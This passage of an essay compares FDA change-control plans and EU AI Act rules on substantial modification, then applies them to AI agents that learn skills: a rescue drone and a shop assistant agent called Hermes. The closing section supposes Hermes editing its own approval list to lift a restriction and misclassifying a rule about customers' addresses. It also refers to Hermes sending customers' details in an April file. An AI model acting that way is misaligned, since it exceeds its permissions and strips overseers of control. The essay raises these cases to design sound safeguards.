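| Patient monitor | Predicting instability before it begins | Yes, because the plan did not include it |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on two more smartphones that meet the planned camera requirements | No |
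| Skin-lesion software | Use by patients instead of healthcare providers | Yes, because it creates risks the plan did not consider |
| Ventilator software | Planned retraining, tested against a different reference standard | Yes, because the manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
| Feeding-tube software | Detecting collapsed lungs as well as misplaced tubes | Yes, because the plan did not include it |

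The second case resembles an agent picking up an ability by accident. The manufacturer retrained the monitor for a planned purpose and then noticed that it could also predict emergencies. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer cannot simply add to the label that the monitor predicts emergencies. The feeding-tube software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but good performance on a new task does not bring that task within the plan.

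The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change fits the plan, which gives it some room to interpret the plan in its own favour. But a device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA can have it seized or seek a court order. Most changes to the plan itself require a new submission, which makes it hard for the manufacturer to widen the plan without FDA noticing.

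There is little experience so far to show how well this works. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using such plans between 2023 and 2025, and called this a missed opportunity to improve the devices.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers far more than medicine. Its high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can get a loan. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

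Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose a provider sells a program that ranks job applicants. An unplanned change to the menu's colour does not affect compliance, so it is not a substantial modification. An unplanned replacement of the ranking model requires a new assessment if it affects the program's accuracy enough to put its compliance in question. So does an unplanned change that turns the program into a tool for deciding whom to dismiss.

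Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation also has to explain how the system will continue to comply. The provider of the ranking program could therefore plan monthly retraining within set limits on accuracy and bias.

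This resembles the American plan, but the Act does not divide the description into FDA's three parts or require a test procedure as detailed as FDA's. The greater difference is that FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas many providers in the EU will assess their own plans.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

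### A change plan for the rescue drone

Neither rule was written for skill libraries. FDA's guidance mostly concerns retraining a model, but an agent may save a skill without changing its model. The AI Act does not specify whether an agent that only adds files to a library "continues to learn". What follows extrapolates from the two rules and is not a proposal by FDA or the EU.

An operator could write a plan for the rescue drone before it learns anything:

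| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The four primitive actions and the approved methods for survey and report |
| What the drone may learn | Methods for scan that use only heatScan or photograph |
| Tests for each new method | It achieves located in simulation and uses no other action |
| When a person must decide | The drone proposes any other kind of method, an action changes, or a drone in use breaks a rule |

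Under this plan, the drone could start using photoScan as soon as the method passed the tests. It would have to refer fileReport to the operator, because the plan allows no new methods for report. The plan also restricts which actions a new method can use. If it allowed any method that achieved located, the drone could learn to scan by taking a photograph and immediately sending its files.

In this example, the plan permits only one new way to scan. A drone that could also choose its route and height might learn hundreds of ways. None of them could transmit a photograph, because the drone can report only through sendPosition, which sends no files. The operator would therefore not need to review them one by one.

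A plan of this kind lets the operator test methods that don't exist yet, by working out the largest library the plan allows and checking it for forbidden plans. If the plan had also allowed new report methods that use sendFiles, this check would have found the combination of photographs and file transmission before the drone had learned either method. The check would serve the same purpose as FDA's assessment of the combined effect of all planned changes.

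The same approach could work with ChatHTN if the planner rejected any proposal from the language model that fell outside the approved plan for change. The approver would then have a bounded library to examine.

Because a language-model agent can act without its skills, its operator would have to enforce the limits on the tools themselves. The shop owner who uses Hermes could let it save skills for formatting files but have it ask her before it sends customers' details to anyone. That rule would have stopped the April file whether or not Hermes had saved the skill about addresses.

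### Why a skill library is harder to plan for

A medical device's planned changes have to stay within its stated purpose, but the shop owner may ask Hermes to sort orders one day and negotiate with a supplier the next. She cannot list every kind of skill it will need, and a permission to learn "anything useful for running the shop" would be too broad to test. A narrow plan for file formatting is feasible, but she would still have to review the skills with the most serious consequences.

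Testing beforehand also becomes less informative as the range of tasks grows. FDA has recognised a related problem with generative AI, and its slides on devices that use generative AI mention a plan for monitoring performance after release as a possible requirement. For Hermes, monitoring would mean recording what each skill caused the agent to send or delete.

Time is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers define clear boundaries for them. But a manufacturer collects independent test cases before it releases an update, whereas Hermes can write a skill from a single conversation and use it minutes later. Few skills are urgent, so the agent could work without a new skill until enough test cases were available, or use it only on copies of files in the meantime.

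Interactions among additions are harder to deal with. A manufacturer that plans three independent changes can produce at most eight versions of its device, including the original, and only has to test the ones it releases. A library of 32 optional skills has more than four billion possible versions. The drone's operator can avoid checking each version by checking the largest permitted library, but this does not work for written skills. The operator of an agent with written skills would have to retest the library as it grew, and compare its behaviour with that of both the original agent and the latest version.

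The plan also needs protection from the agent it governs. If Hermes could edit the file that lists which skills need approval, it could remove its own restriction while trying to be helpful. And if the model that writes a skill also decides whether it fits the plan, the model may classify a rule about customers' addresses as file formatting. The operator should therefore keep the plan where the agent cannot change it, use a separate program to enforce the limits a program can check, and have the agent ask a person about the rest.
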